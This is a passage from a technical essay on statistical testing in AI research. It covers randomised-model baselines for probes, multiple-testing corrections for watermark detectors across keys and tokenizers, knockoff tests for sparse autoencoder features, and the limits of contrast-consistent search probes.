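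| Randomise all weights | The architecture and the input | Everything learned in training | Does the result depend on training at all? |
| Randomise the layers but keep the word embeddings | What the model has learned about single words | What the trained layers compute | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| Randomise one block of layers | The rest of the model | That block's computation | Does the result depend on this block? |
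| Rotate the activations at random | Distances and angles between activations | The role of particular directions | Does the result depend on particular directions? |
| Use a partly trained version | What the model had learned by then | Later training | Did later training produce the result? |

A badly chosen randomisation can give the same result whether or not the original finding was real. If a tester rotates the activations and trains a new linear probe, the probe can learn rotated weights and be just as accurate as before, so p is 1 either way. Rotation is informative only if the tester keeps the original probe. Shuffling the labels brings a probe's accuracy down to chance, but its answers may remain as stable as before, because stability depends largely on how far the edits move the activations.

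*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the recipe to three probing results, using 100 randomised models for each. For film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on randomised models. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on randomised models. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the word embeddings and remains after passing through random layers.

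The third result concerned an earlier finding that a linear probe can read the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, the word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and they still explained about 38% after passing through randomised layers. The trained layers improved on the embeddings only slightly, so comparing the probe with guessing alone would have wrongly attributed all of its accuracy to those layers. By the last layers, though, the gap between the trained and randomised models was far too large to be chance.

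The paper calls this kind of test a low bar. A probe that passes has found something that training produced, but the model may not use it, and several incompatible accounts of the model's computation may pass equally well.

### Comparing with every possible rearrangement

When there are few ways to shuffle the labels, a tester can try them all. Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) did this for eleven languages in *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*. To find out whether watermarks work better in some language families than in others, they split the variation in detection rates into differences between families and differences within them. With ordinary prompts for text continuation, differences between families accounted for 89.4% of the variation on average.

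Much of this share could arise by chance, because six of the eight families contained only one language and so had no internal variation. The researchers recalculated the share for all 4,620 ways of assigning the eleven languages to families of the same sizes, and the average was about 70%. The real figure was still unusually high (p = 0.0022). For one measure of text quality, the share between families was slightly below the 71.6% expected by chance, though at 69.3% it could look like a strong pattern.

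Rearrangement also gives an exact test of whether two models share an origin, for example whether one company built its model by further training another's. Each layer of a model contains many units that can be swapped, along with all their connections, without changing the model's output. Training from scratch starts with random weights, so every order of the units is equally likely. If two models were trained independently, the seventeenth unit in one is no more likely to resemble the seventeenth unit in the other than to resemble any other unit in that layer.

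To test whether two models share an origin, the tester measures how similar the units in matching positions are, then reorders one model's units at random 99 times and measures again each time. If the real order gives the highest similarity, p is 1/100. The p-value is valid even if the two models learned from the same data, because shared data may produce similar units but does not put them in the same positions. It is valid only if the training procedure treats all the units in a layer alike. Someone who copied a model could shuffle its units before release, which would hide the shared origin from this version of the test.

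### Stability checks for AI data analysts

An AI agent can now take a dataset and a question, run a full statistical analysis and write up an answer. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) builds a null distribution for an agent's answers, because an agent can be biased even when it gives the same answer across many runs with small changes. A user who relies on that stability might trust a biased answer.

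The experiment used two kinds of perturbation. The first kind is harmless and should not affect a competent analyst: adding irrelevant columns, making the column names generic or mixing them up, or telling the agent beforehand that the answer is probably yes or probably no. The second kind shuffles the values in every column independently, which removes any relationship between the columns. For each of eleven datasets, GPT-5.2-Codex answered a yes-or-no question on a scale from 0 to 100. It did this 100 times with only harmless changes and 100 times with harmless changes to shuffled data.

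The answers then had to pass two checks. The Yes check asks whether the average answer on the real data is significantly above 50. The Overlap check compares the distribution of answers on real data, f, with the distribution on shuffled data, g:

overlap = ∫ min(f(x), g(x)) dx.

Identical distributions have an overlap of 1 and completely separate ones an overlap of 0. Rewolinski and colleagues required a value below 0.2.

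Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both. The remaining dataset, on schools in California, passed the Yes check with an average of 55.8 and a p-value of 0.002, but failed the overlap check with an overlap of 0.28. The agent leaned towards yes, but its answers were not clearly different from those it gave when there was nothing to find.

The p-value of 0.002 shows how repetition can mislead. The answers had a standard deviation of 19.9, so the average of 100 runs has a standard error of about 2, and 55.8 is 2.9 standard errors above 50. The same average over 400 runs would be 5.8 standard errors above 50, although the agent would have seen no new data. The p-value is about the agent's tendency to say yes about this one dataset. More runs measure that tendency more precisely, but they don't show whether it is justified.

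The Overlap check's threshold of 0.2 does not correspond to a known false positive rate. The check also shuffles every column, which breaks the relationships among the explanatory variables, so an agent might answer differently because the records look implausible. Shuffling only the outcome column would avoid this.

### How many observations are in twenty edited copies?

The same problem affects edited copies of a text. Suppose k readings each have variance σ², and the average correlation between two of them is r. The variance of their mean is

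(σ²/k) · (1 + (k − 1)r).

If the readings were independent, the variance would be σ² divided by their number. The k copies are therefore worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent readings. With r = 0.5, 20 copies count as about 1.9. However many copies the tester makes, the effective number never exceeds 1/r, which is 2 in this case.

Ignoring the correlation makes a result look far more significant than it is. With 20 copies and r = 0.5, the true standard error of the mean is 3.2 times what the formula for independent readings gives. Correcting for this reduces a z-score of 4 to about 1.2 and raises the p-value from 1 in 30,000 to about 1 in 9.

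To estimate r, the tester edits many signal-free texts and calculates the intraclass correlation described earlier, which measures how strongly readings on different copies of the same text go together. In the example where scores depended on repeated formatting, r was 0.9, so 20 copies would count as only 1.1 independent copies. Extra copies therefore add little evidence when readings are also highly stable on signal-free texts. The tester should leave out watermarked texts, because differences between marked and unmarked texts would inflate r.

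*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) gives a real example using physics problems. Each problem came in four versions that differed in one irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. A computer algebra system proved that the detail could not affect the answer. Yet for half the problems, the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was noticeably less confident in the correct answer on at least one version. In the kinetic energy example, it answered correctly all four times, but the probability it gave to the correct answer was almost two-thirds lower with a floor area of 80 square metres than with 10.

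The researchers trained a probe to predict from the model's activations which problems would have this effect. They measured its performance with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen affected problem gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unaffected one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. A probe that averaged the activations over all four versions reached 0.760, compared with 0.747 for one that used a single version.

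If the probe's scores follow normal distributions with equal variance in both groups, this gain is equivalent to having about 1.1 independent readings instead of one, or a correlation of roughly 0.85 between versions. The estimate is rough because the researchers tuned the two probes separately and tested them on only 135 problems. The small gain makes sense because the four prompts are nearly identical, so most of the probe's errors probably come from the problem itself and recur in every version. Mishra and colleagues accordingly treated each problem as the unit of evidence. They kept all its versions on the same side of the train-test split and resampled whole problems to calculate uncertainty.

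### Measured false positive rates

The number of independent texts also limits how low a false positive rate a tester can confirm. If the true rate is q, the chance of seeing no flags in n independent signal-free texts is (1 − q)ⁿ, or about e^(−nq). This falls to 5% when nq is about 3, so a tester who sees no flags can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n (the "rule of three"). Confirming a rate below 0.01% at that confidence takes about 30,000 independent signal-free texts with no flags. Twenty edited copies each of 1,500 texts would not be enough, because copies of the same text are not independent.

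*TANGO* (Arabi, Weinberger and colleagues, 2026) tests a watermark for diffusion language models, which fill in the words of a text in no fixed order. The watermark sorts the vocabulary into three colour classes and favours a certain relation between the colours of tokens two places apart. Unmarked text should satisfy the relation a third of the time. With the vocabulary of the model LLaDA, the detector flagged none of 500 ordinary web texts at a z-score threshold of 4. By the rule of three, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 0.6%. *TANGO* gives 0.74% because it uses a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end. The normal formula predicts a rate of 0.003%, which 500 texts are far too few to check.

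With the vocabulary of another model, Dream, the detector flagged 3 of 300 web texts, or 1%, which is about 300 times the predicted rate. Three flags are few, but even the lower end of a 95% interval, about 0.2%, is still far above the prediction. Texts made of random tokens scored very close to the formula's predictions for both models, but they satisfy the formula's assumptions by construction and so could not have revealed the problem. In real prose, neighbouring words are related in meaning, and TANGO assigns colours partly by meaning. A version that grouped similar words even more closely had a false positive rate of 30.5%.

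Ordinary texts had an average z-score of 1.07 with Dream's vocabulary, when it should have been zero. If the excess of matching pairs per token stays the same, the average grows with the square root of the length, so it would be about 2.1 for texts four times as long. A threshold that works for short texts could then flag many long ordinary texts. *DenMark* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a watermark designed to survive rewriting, avoids this by comparing each text only with unmarked texts of similar length.

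Ma and colleagues also tested 100 different keys, since any one key may favour common phrases. With the detector set for a false positive rate of 1%, the actual rate averaged 0.61% across keys for one model and 0.63% for another, and the worst keys reached 0.96% and 0.98% respectively. The rule of three also applies to keys, so 100 keys without a failure are consistent with up to 3% of all keys exceeding the intended rate.

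The test in *TextSeal* reaches much lower false-positive rates because it uses a million Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each. The measured rate followed the theoretical one closely down to about 1 in 10,000, where 100 false flags are expected. At 1 in a million, only one is expected, so even this test provides almost no evidence about smaller p-values, and a p-value as small as the insect passage's depends entirely on the formula.

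A threshold set on a large sample of one kind of text may also be wrong for another. Nemecek and colleagues set one threshold for all eleven languages, at the level that 1% of the combined unmarked texts exceeded. With the Unigram watermark on Google's Gemma, the detector found none of the watermarked texts in any language, even though the watermark was clearly present, with an average AUROC of 0.986. Separate thresholds for each language raised the detection rate to 79.9%.

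Most of the problem came from unmarked replies in which the model had switched away from the prompt's language. These raised the shared threshold to 14.14. Without them, the threshold was 4.53, and the detector found 98.7% of the watermarked texts that were in the right language. Someone who tested only the original detector would have got a false negative result in all eleven languages.

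## Correcting for the number of things tried

If a tester runs a detector with a 1% false positive rate in a hundred independent ways and reports the best result, the chance of a false positive is about 63%. Such searches are easy to overlook because each step can feel like an ordinary choice in the analysis.

| Choice | How it becomes a search |
|---|---|
| Key | Score the text with every key in use |
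| Tokenizer | Split the text into tokens as each candidate model would |
| Text segment | Score many passages and report the highest |
| Layer | Train a probe on every layer and keep the most accurate |
| Direction | Try many directions in the activations |
| Feature | Rank thousands of features by how well they track a property |
| Perturbation | Try many edits and report those that left the reading unchanged |

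*Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who switch between plotting and testing so often that they "lose track of which came first". The choice of setting made a large difference in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), which compared a probe with a model's own answers about where researchers had altered its activations. At one shared setting, the probe was right 83.1% of the time and the model 37.7%. At a setting selected to suit the model, its answers were right 89.6% of the time. The paper discloses that the researchers chose their main analysis after seeing results for the whole range of settings.

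Each choice a tester varies multiplies the number of tests. A tester who examines 32 layers, tries 20 directions in each, and repeats everything with 5 families of perturbations runs 3,200 tests. If there is no signal, a 1% significance threshold gives 32 false positives on average, and any of them could look like a discovery if the tester reported it alone.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With 3,200 tests, keeping the chance of any false positive to at most 5% requires each test to have a p-value of at most 0.05/3,200, or 1 in 64,000. A tester who gets p-values by ranking the real result among randomised ones would need at least 63,999 randomised versions to reach that threshold.

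### Passing any test or passing all of them

A tester who runs several tests and counts passing any of them as success needs to correct for the number of tests. With five independent tests, each with a 5% false positive rate, the overall false positive rate is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

If a text has to pass all five tests, no correction is needed, because it must pass the first one, and that happens by chance only 5% of the time. The probability of passing all five by chance is 5% if the tests always agree, and 0.05⁵, or about 0.00003%, if they are independent.

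Some drug trials require success on only one of several outcomes, and others require it on all of them. A trial of a burn treatment might count either faster healing or less scarring as success, while a migraine drug might have to relieve both the pain and the other symptom that bothers the patient most.

An invariance test requires a pass on every perturbation, so its strength depends on how different the perturbations are. In the earlier example, requiring a second flag after a light edit lowered the false positive rate only from 1% to 0.9%, but requiring one after removing repeated formatting lowered it to 0.1%. Varied perturbations also cause more misses. If a real signal passes each of five independent tests 90% of the time, it passes all five only 59% of the time.

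A tester who picks the perturbations after seeing the results loses most of this protection. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false positive rate, at least five will pass by chance about 0.26% of the time. A tester who reports only five that passed, as if no others had been run, would state a false positive rate of 0.00003%, which is too low by a factor of about 8,000.

### Trying several tokenizers

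Most watermark detectors have to split a text into the same tokens as the model that wrote it, but the tokenizer that does the splitting varies from model to model. Wang and Li (2026) show in *ByteMark* that "watermark" is one token for Qwen2.5 but three for TinyLlama. When they gave detectors the wrong tokenizer, the detection rate fell from 99.6% to about 1.5% for a green-list detector and from 100% to 0.6% for SynthID-Text.

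Someone checking a text of unknown origin may try every plausible tokenizer. Wang and Li tried six on human-written texts, flagging a text if any of the six scores passed its own 1% threshold. This flagged between 5.4% and 5.8% of the texts, depending on the watermark, which is close to the 5.85% expected from six independent tests. The false positives overlap so little because changing the tokenizer changes many of the tokens, and with them the keyed values that the detector adds up.

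Requiring a flag from all six tokenizers would be useless here, since a real watermark normally shows up with only one. The tester has to accept a flag from any of them and correct for the search. For K tokenizers with p-values p₁ to p_K and an intended false positive rate α, the Bonferroni correction works because

P(at least one pⱼ ≤ α/K) ≤ P(p₁ ≤ α/K) + … + P(p_K ≤ α/K) ≤ α.

The first step holds whether or not the tests are independent. With six tokenizers and α = 1%, each p-value must be below about 0.167%.

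Maximum-score calibration reaches the same goal by experiment. The tester scores many signal-free texts with all six tokenizers, records only the highest score for each text, and sets the threshold so that 1% of these maximum scores exceed it. If the six scores always agreed, this threshold would be no higher than for a single tokenizer, but the Bonferroni threshold would still be stricter. When the tokenizers' errors overlap as little as Wang and Li measured, the two methods should give similar thresholds.

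Either correction makes a real watermark harder to detect. The Bonferroni correction raises the z-score threshold from 2.33 to 2.94. In the earlier example, where 65% of tokens are green, the expected z-score reaches 2.33 at about 60 tokens and 2.94 at about 96, so the search requires about 60% more text. If the right tokenizer is not among the candidates, the search will almost certainly miss the watermark, however long the text is.

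ByteMark avoids the search by attaching the watermark to the bytes that encode the text's characters, which are the same whichever model wrote it. A single detector found 99.5% of watermarked texts from three models with different tokenizers. But all participating companies have to share a key, and a leak would expose every company's watermark.

### One key for every user

A company could also give each user a separate key, so that it can trace a text to an account. Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, point out that detection then becomes a search over users. The usual detector scores the text with every key and flags it if the highest score passes a threshold. If an unmarked text passes with any one key with probability q, the false positive rate for K independent keys is

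1 − (1 − q)^K.

With q at 1 in 10,000, the rate is 0.2% for 20 keys, 18% for 2,000 and almost 100% for 100,000. It never exceeds Kq, so it grows at most in proportion to the number of keys, not exponentially as Fu and Russell say.

In their experiment, the false positive rate rose from 17.8% with 20 keys to 29.5% with 2,000. Both figures are high partly because the researchers tuned the thresholds on a separate set of texts instead of setting them to meet a low target false positive rate.

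Trying several keys can raise the false positive rate even when each key works as intended. *MarkTune* (2025) reports testing watermarked text with ten wrong keys, each of which produced a false positive about 1% of the time, as intended. The paper concludes that false positives between keys are negligible, which is reasonable if the detector checks one key at a time. A detector that accepted a match with any of the ten could have a false positive rate of up to about 10%.

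A company can correct for testing many keys if its texts are long enough. With a million users and an overall false positive rate of 1%, the test for each key needs a false positive rate of 1 in 100 million, or a z-score of about 5.6. In the 65% example, that takes about 350 tokens instead of 60.

Fu and Russell propose reserving some tokens for a watermark that all users share and using the rest for the user's own key. The detector can then look for the shared watermark with a single test, however many users there are. A stricter version also requires the best user key to pass its own threshold. Its false positive rate did not grow with the number of keys (17.3% with 20 keys and 9.5% with 2,000), but it was still far too high for accusing anyone. The shared watermark leaves fewer tokens for the user's key, and overall accuracy, which includes naming the right user, was slightly lower at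 2,000 keys (68.9% instead of 72.1%).

### Finding a passage and then testing it

A long document may contain only a short watermarked passage. If a tester finds the most suspicious passage and then tests it using the same scores, the p-value is too small. Wei and colleagues give an example using unmarked text, where each token's p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the tester stops at the first p-value below 0.05, it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.05, so the chance that it is below 0.01 is 20% instead of 1%.

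The tester could use the odd-numbered tokens to find the passage and the even-numbered ones to test it. FissionGuard, the method that Wei and colleagues developed, instead divides the evidence within each token. It converts the token's p-value to a standard normal score Z, draws a random number V from the same distribution, and calculates

alarm score = (Z − V)/√2

validation score = (Z + V)/√2.

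In unmarked text, Z and V are independent standard normal numbers, so their sum and difference are independent too. The software can therefore use the alarm scores to choose a passage and then test it with the validation scores, which are independent of that choice. In watermarked text, both scores contain some of the signal because both include Z. The added noise reduces the signal in each to 0.71 times its original strength, about as much as halving the length of the text would.

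FissionGuard monitors a continuing stream of text and may report many passages. A Bonferroni correction would limit the chance of making any false reports, but it would require stricter and stricter thresholds as the stream went on. Wei and colleagues instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reports that are false. A rate of 10% may be acceptable for cleaning up training data but not for accusing a student.

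In 200 simulated streams for each of four arrangements of watermarked text, testing passages with the same scores used to locate them gave a false discovery rate of 17% to 22%, against a target of 10%. FissionGuard's rate was about 4%, and the passages it reported still contained more than 96% of the watermarked tokens.

FissionGuard can also test whether more than, say, a quarter of a passage is watermarked. It leaves out the quarter of tokens with the strongest evidence and checks whether the rest still look watermarked. On text from Mistral and Qwen, fewer than 1% of the reported passages fell short of that share. The guarantee assumes that the keyed random values at unmarked positions are independent. Repeated formatting like that in the insect passage would break this assumption unless the software removed the repeats first.

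### Testing features against fake copies

Searches inside a model can be much larger. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as combinations of a few features drawn from a list of thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) used an autoencoder with 32,768 features to look for those that help separate positive from negative film reviews in Pythia-70M, a small open model.

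He used a method called model-X knockoffs, which compares each feature with a fake copy:

1. Select the features to test. Enkhbayar took the 512 with the highest average activation over 4,096 sentences from reviews.
2. Generate a fake copy, or knockoff, of each feature. The knockoffs should be correlated with one another and with the other features just as the real ones are, but they are made without using the review labels.
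3. Train one classifier on all 1,024 real and fake features.
4. For each feature, calculate W, the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
5. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most 0.1, and keep the features with W ≥ t.

A useless feature is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of features that score far below their knockoffs therefore estimates how many useless ones score far above theirs, and the ratio in the last step estimates the false discovery rate. Enkhbayar's threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. The ratio stays below 0.1 only if at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or lower.

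This reasoning requires knowing the joint distribution of the features. Enkhbayar approximated it with a normal distribution, which fits poorly when features are often exactly zero. Two of his ten highest-ranked features were active on fewer than 7% of the sentences, but a knockoff drawn from a normal distribution is almost never zero. A useless feature may then no longer be equally likely to score above or below its knockoff.

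*ARK* (Fan, Gao and Lv, 2023) cites a good deal of evidence that knockoffs still work when the assumed distribution is somewhat wrong. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) shows that if ε measures how far the assumed distribution is from the real one, the false discovery rate can rise from q to at most about q·e^ε. With q = 10% and ε = 0.5, that would be about 16%. The value of ε for Enkhbayar's features is unknown.

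Choosing the 512 most active features did not bias the test, because that step did not use the labels. But it excluded 98% of the features, including any that are rare but informative. Enkhbayar also concludes that about three quarters of the tested features are noise or spurious correlations, but this does not follow from the test. The test measures whether a feature adds information to the other 511, so a feature that tracks sentiment well can be rejected because it duplicates another one.

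Passing the test also doesn't mean the model uses the feature. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, make this point about statistical selection in general. They gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a statistical method ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", but removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They say they picked this example after their main analysis. In their wider comparison, they chose features using 7,063 prompts and measured the effects on 1,755 others.

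### Choosing what is stable and then reporting its stability

Selecting features for their high W creates a gap in W between the selected and rejected features, even when there is no signal. If you take the top quarter of a set of random numbers from a normal distribution, their average is about twice the average size of the rest. Enkhbayar selected features for their high W, then reported that their average W was 5.4 times the average size of W among the rejected ones and took this as a sign of strong signal. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this kind of reasoning circular analysis, because the same data are used both to choose what to test and to test it.

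The same mistake can make features look invariant. Suppose each of 1,000 features has a reading that survives any given edit 70% of the time. A tester makes ten independent edits and keeps the features whose readings survived at least nine. About 149 features qualify by luck, and their average stability on those ten edits is 92%. On ten new edits, it would fall back to 70%.

In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated noisy scores for a set of candidates, picked the candidate with the highest score, and calculated an ordinary 90% confidence interval for its true value. When there was no real signal, the interval contained the true value less than 1% of the time. With a strong signal, it did so 89% of the time, because the candidate with the highest true value nearly always got the highest score.

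A Bonferroni correction only partly solves this problem. In another simulation, where one candidate was truly the best, 90% intervals with the correction contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when a different candidate won by luck.

A better solution is to choose with one set of perturbations and measure stability with another. Robbani (2026) did this in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, searching 1,089 locations inside the model Mistral-7B. Most were attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. He wanted to find out whether the model's activations place demographic groups close together when the groups give similar answers in real opinion surveys. He varied the wording of the prompt using four templates.

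Robbani first used maximum-score calibration. He shuffled the group labels many times and, after each shuffle, recorded the highest correlation that any of the 1,024 heads reached. The 95th percentile of these maximums ranged from 0.34 to 0.46 across the six pairs of attributes he studied. With the real labels, the best head exceeded this threshold for every pair, with correlations from 0.45 to 0.74.

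He then chose the best head using three templates and scored it on the fourth. In a separate check, he chose it using half of the groups and scored it on the other half. For groups defined by age and political party, the correlation fell from 0.74 to between 0.59 and 0.63. For race and religion, it fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32, so at least a quarter of the original correlation, and perhaps half, came from choosing the best head on the same data used to score it.

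Held-out perturbations correct for chance in the selection, but not for a bias they share with the perturbations used for selection. If a feature responds to repeated formatting, it will stay stable on ten held-out synonym swaps just as it did on the first ten, because synonym swaps leave the formatting unchanged. The held-out set should therefore include a different kind of edit.

Repeatedly dividing the same data doesn't provide new evidence either. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) chose layers using ten topics and evaluated them on fifteen others, then repeated this for twenty divisions of the same topics. Concept directions were more reliable in English than in Hausa, and in Hausa than in Yoruba, in all 77 comparisons that could be completed. The paper describes this as a check on the choice of topics, not a replication, because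 every division used the same observations.

For sparse autoencoders, the perturbation may be a change of random training seed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) notes that autoencoders trained on the same activations with different seeds can learn substantially different features, and builds new autoencoders from the features that recur. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64%, 56% or almost none of the features were stable across seeds, depending on the sparsity setting. A researcher who keeps only the recurring features can't cite their recurrence in those runs as evidence that they are real. The researcher would need to train another autoencoder with a new seed and count how many of the chosen features appear again.

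## Consistency of probes on a model's activations

Consistency can also be the objective used to train a probe. Researchers have no list of a model's beliefs to use as labels when training a probe for whether the model takes a statement to be true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed training the probe on consistency alone. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, so a probe that detects truth should give them opposite readings.

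### Contrast-consistent search

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts from a set of yes-or-no questions without answers:

1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair.
2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Without this normalisation, the probe could simply detect the last word.
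4. Train a linear probe, which gives each text a probability of being true, to minimise a loss.

If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the one for the "No" text, the loss on one question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe that always returned 0.5 would also make it zero, so the second term pushes the smaller probability towards zero. A probe that returns 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while one that returns 0.5 twice has a loss of 0.25. The probe's answer to the question is "yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above one half. CCS sorts the questions into two groups but doesn't identify which group is "yes", so Burns and colleagues scored it with whichever assignment was more accurate.

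CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five language models. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for their tendency to favour one answer, and a probe trained on the correct labels averaged 83.7%. The accuracy of CCS also varied about half as much across prompt wordings as that of the models' answers.

### Any yes-or-no feature has zero loss

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions is. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as 1 if the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then

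[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0.

The second term is min(h, 1 − h)², which is also zero because h is always 0 or 1. The loss is therefore zero, its minimum, and the probe's answer to every question is h. A set of 100 questions has 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments of 0 and 1, and each has a probe with zero loss.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Replacing both of a probe's probabilities with one minus their value on any set of questions reverses its answers to those questions without changing the loss. This requires the loss's second term to treat values near 1 like values near 0, which the original version did not quite do. Under this condition, for any probe that CCS finds, there is a probe with the same loss for any other feature.

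So a low loss is not evidence that the probe learned truth rather than another feature it could have learned equally well, because the likelihood ratio between the two is 1. The trained probe's consistency on its training questions is not separate evidence either, since training selected the probe for that consistency.

The theorems show that these probes exist as mathematical functions. A linear probe may be unable to compute some of these functions from a model's activations, and training may never find others. In practice, the result depends on which features are prominent in the activations, and finding this out requires experiments.

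### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They then added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. For each set of prompts, original and altered, they trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their starting weights. On the original prompts, the probes generally recovered the sentiment of the review. On the altered prompts, their accuracy on sentiment was 50%, the same as guessing. A substantial number of them instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

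A probe can sort pairs by their last word even though both texts in a pair end with the same word, which would be expected to cancel out. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that a model may also represent combinations of features, such as "positive" together with "Banana". Suppose that, along some direction in the activations, the "positive" text in a pair scores 3 points more than the "negative" text if both end in "Banana", but only 1 point more if both end in "Shed". Normalisation subtracts the average difference of 2, leaving +1 for every "Banana" pair and −1 for every "Shed" pair. A probe along this direction is therefore perfectly consistent and sorts the pairs by their last word.

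In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have been tracking whether Alice's word matches the word at the end of the text, instead of an opinion, since this would produce the same readings.

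A third experiment left Alice's opinion unstated. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the examples in the prompt showed Alice, an anti-capitalist, refusing to answer "company". On new texts about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, although they did well on other topics. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this result on three other models. The distractions also had less effect on an instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, where Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the probes tracked it.

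The consistency requirement may have contributed little even when CCS worked. A simpler method, principal component analysis, finds the direction along which the differences between the texts in each pair vary most, without using consistency. Its answers agreed with those of CCS more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. Farquhar and colleagues also doubt that stricter consistency rules would solve the problem, because the beliefs of a character the model is simulating can satisfy the same rules as the model's own beliefs.

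### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues proposed a way to remove distractions like "Banana". They average the activations of the two texts in each pair, group pairs with similar averages, and normalise each group separately. In the example above, this subtracts 3 from the "Banana" pairs and 1 from the "Shed" pairs, so a probe can no longer use that direction. The grouping should not remove the truth signal, because the average of a statement and its negation should be the same whichever is true. Laurito and colleagues note that this assumption seems to hold in practice but needs more testing.

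The table gives their results for the model Mistral-7B on film reviews, measured as accuracy on the sentiment of the review.

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | Principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | Principal component | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

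The method removes a rival signal only if that signal divides the prompts into visible groups. If every prompt called for the same character's answers, there would be no groups to separate, and the probe could still track that character's beliefs.

### Changing the form of a statement

Most later work trains probes on statements that people have labelled true or false, then perturbs the statements. A probe trained on these labels is less likely to pick up a random word, but it may respond to how the statements are phrased rather than to whether they are true.

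Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos and stray punctuation to statements, rearranged them into the word order of the Star Wars character Yoda, negated them, and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered set, so a drop in performance could not come from an old probe meeting unfamiliar text. The study covered ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families and four datasets. To measure how unfamiliar a text is to a model, they used perplexity,

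exp(−(1/N) Σ ln P(token | earlier tokens)),

where N is the number of tokens. If the model gave each token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20.

On simple statements in their original form, two kinds of probe on Llama 3.1 8B and a method that asks the model directly all had an AUROC of at least 0.96 (0.5 is guessing). All three did worse as perplexity rose. The decline was about as steep for questions the model answered correctly in an ordinary test, so it did not come only from gaps in the model's knowledge. It was steepest for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and almost absent for Gemma-3 4B. The size of the effect is uncertain, because for one combination of model, probe and dataset the paper gives a slope of −1.76 in one analysis and −0.53 in another.

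The AUROC may instead have dropped because some edits destroyed the content. A typo in a city's name can make a statement impossible to judge, and heavier noise both raises perplexity and removes information. Asking people whether they can still understand the altered statements would help show whether the edits were too strong. Translation avoids most of this problem. It noticeably lowered the AUROC without measurably raising perplexity, which suggests that unfamiliar form, at least as perplexity measures it, is not the only cause. Errors in the machine translations could account for part of the drop.

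Negation did not harm the retrained non-linear probes. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used negation in a stricter test. They trained probes on affirmative statements and applied the same probes to negated ones. The rival explanation is that the probes detect association between words rather than truth. "Paris" and "France" are associated in both "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in France", so a probe that detects association would do well on the affirmative statements and get the negated ones backwards.

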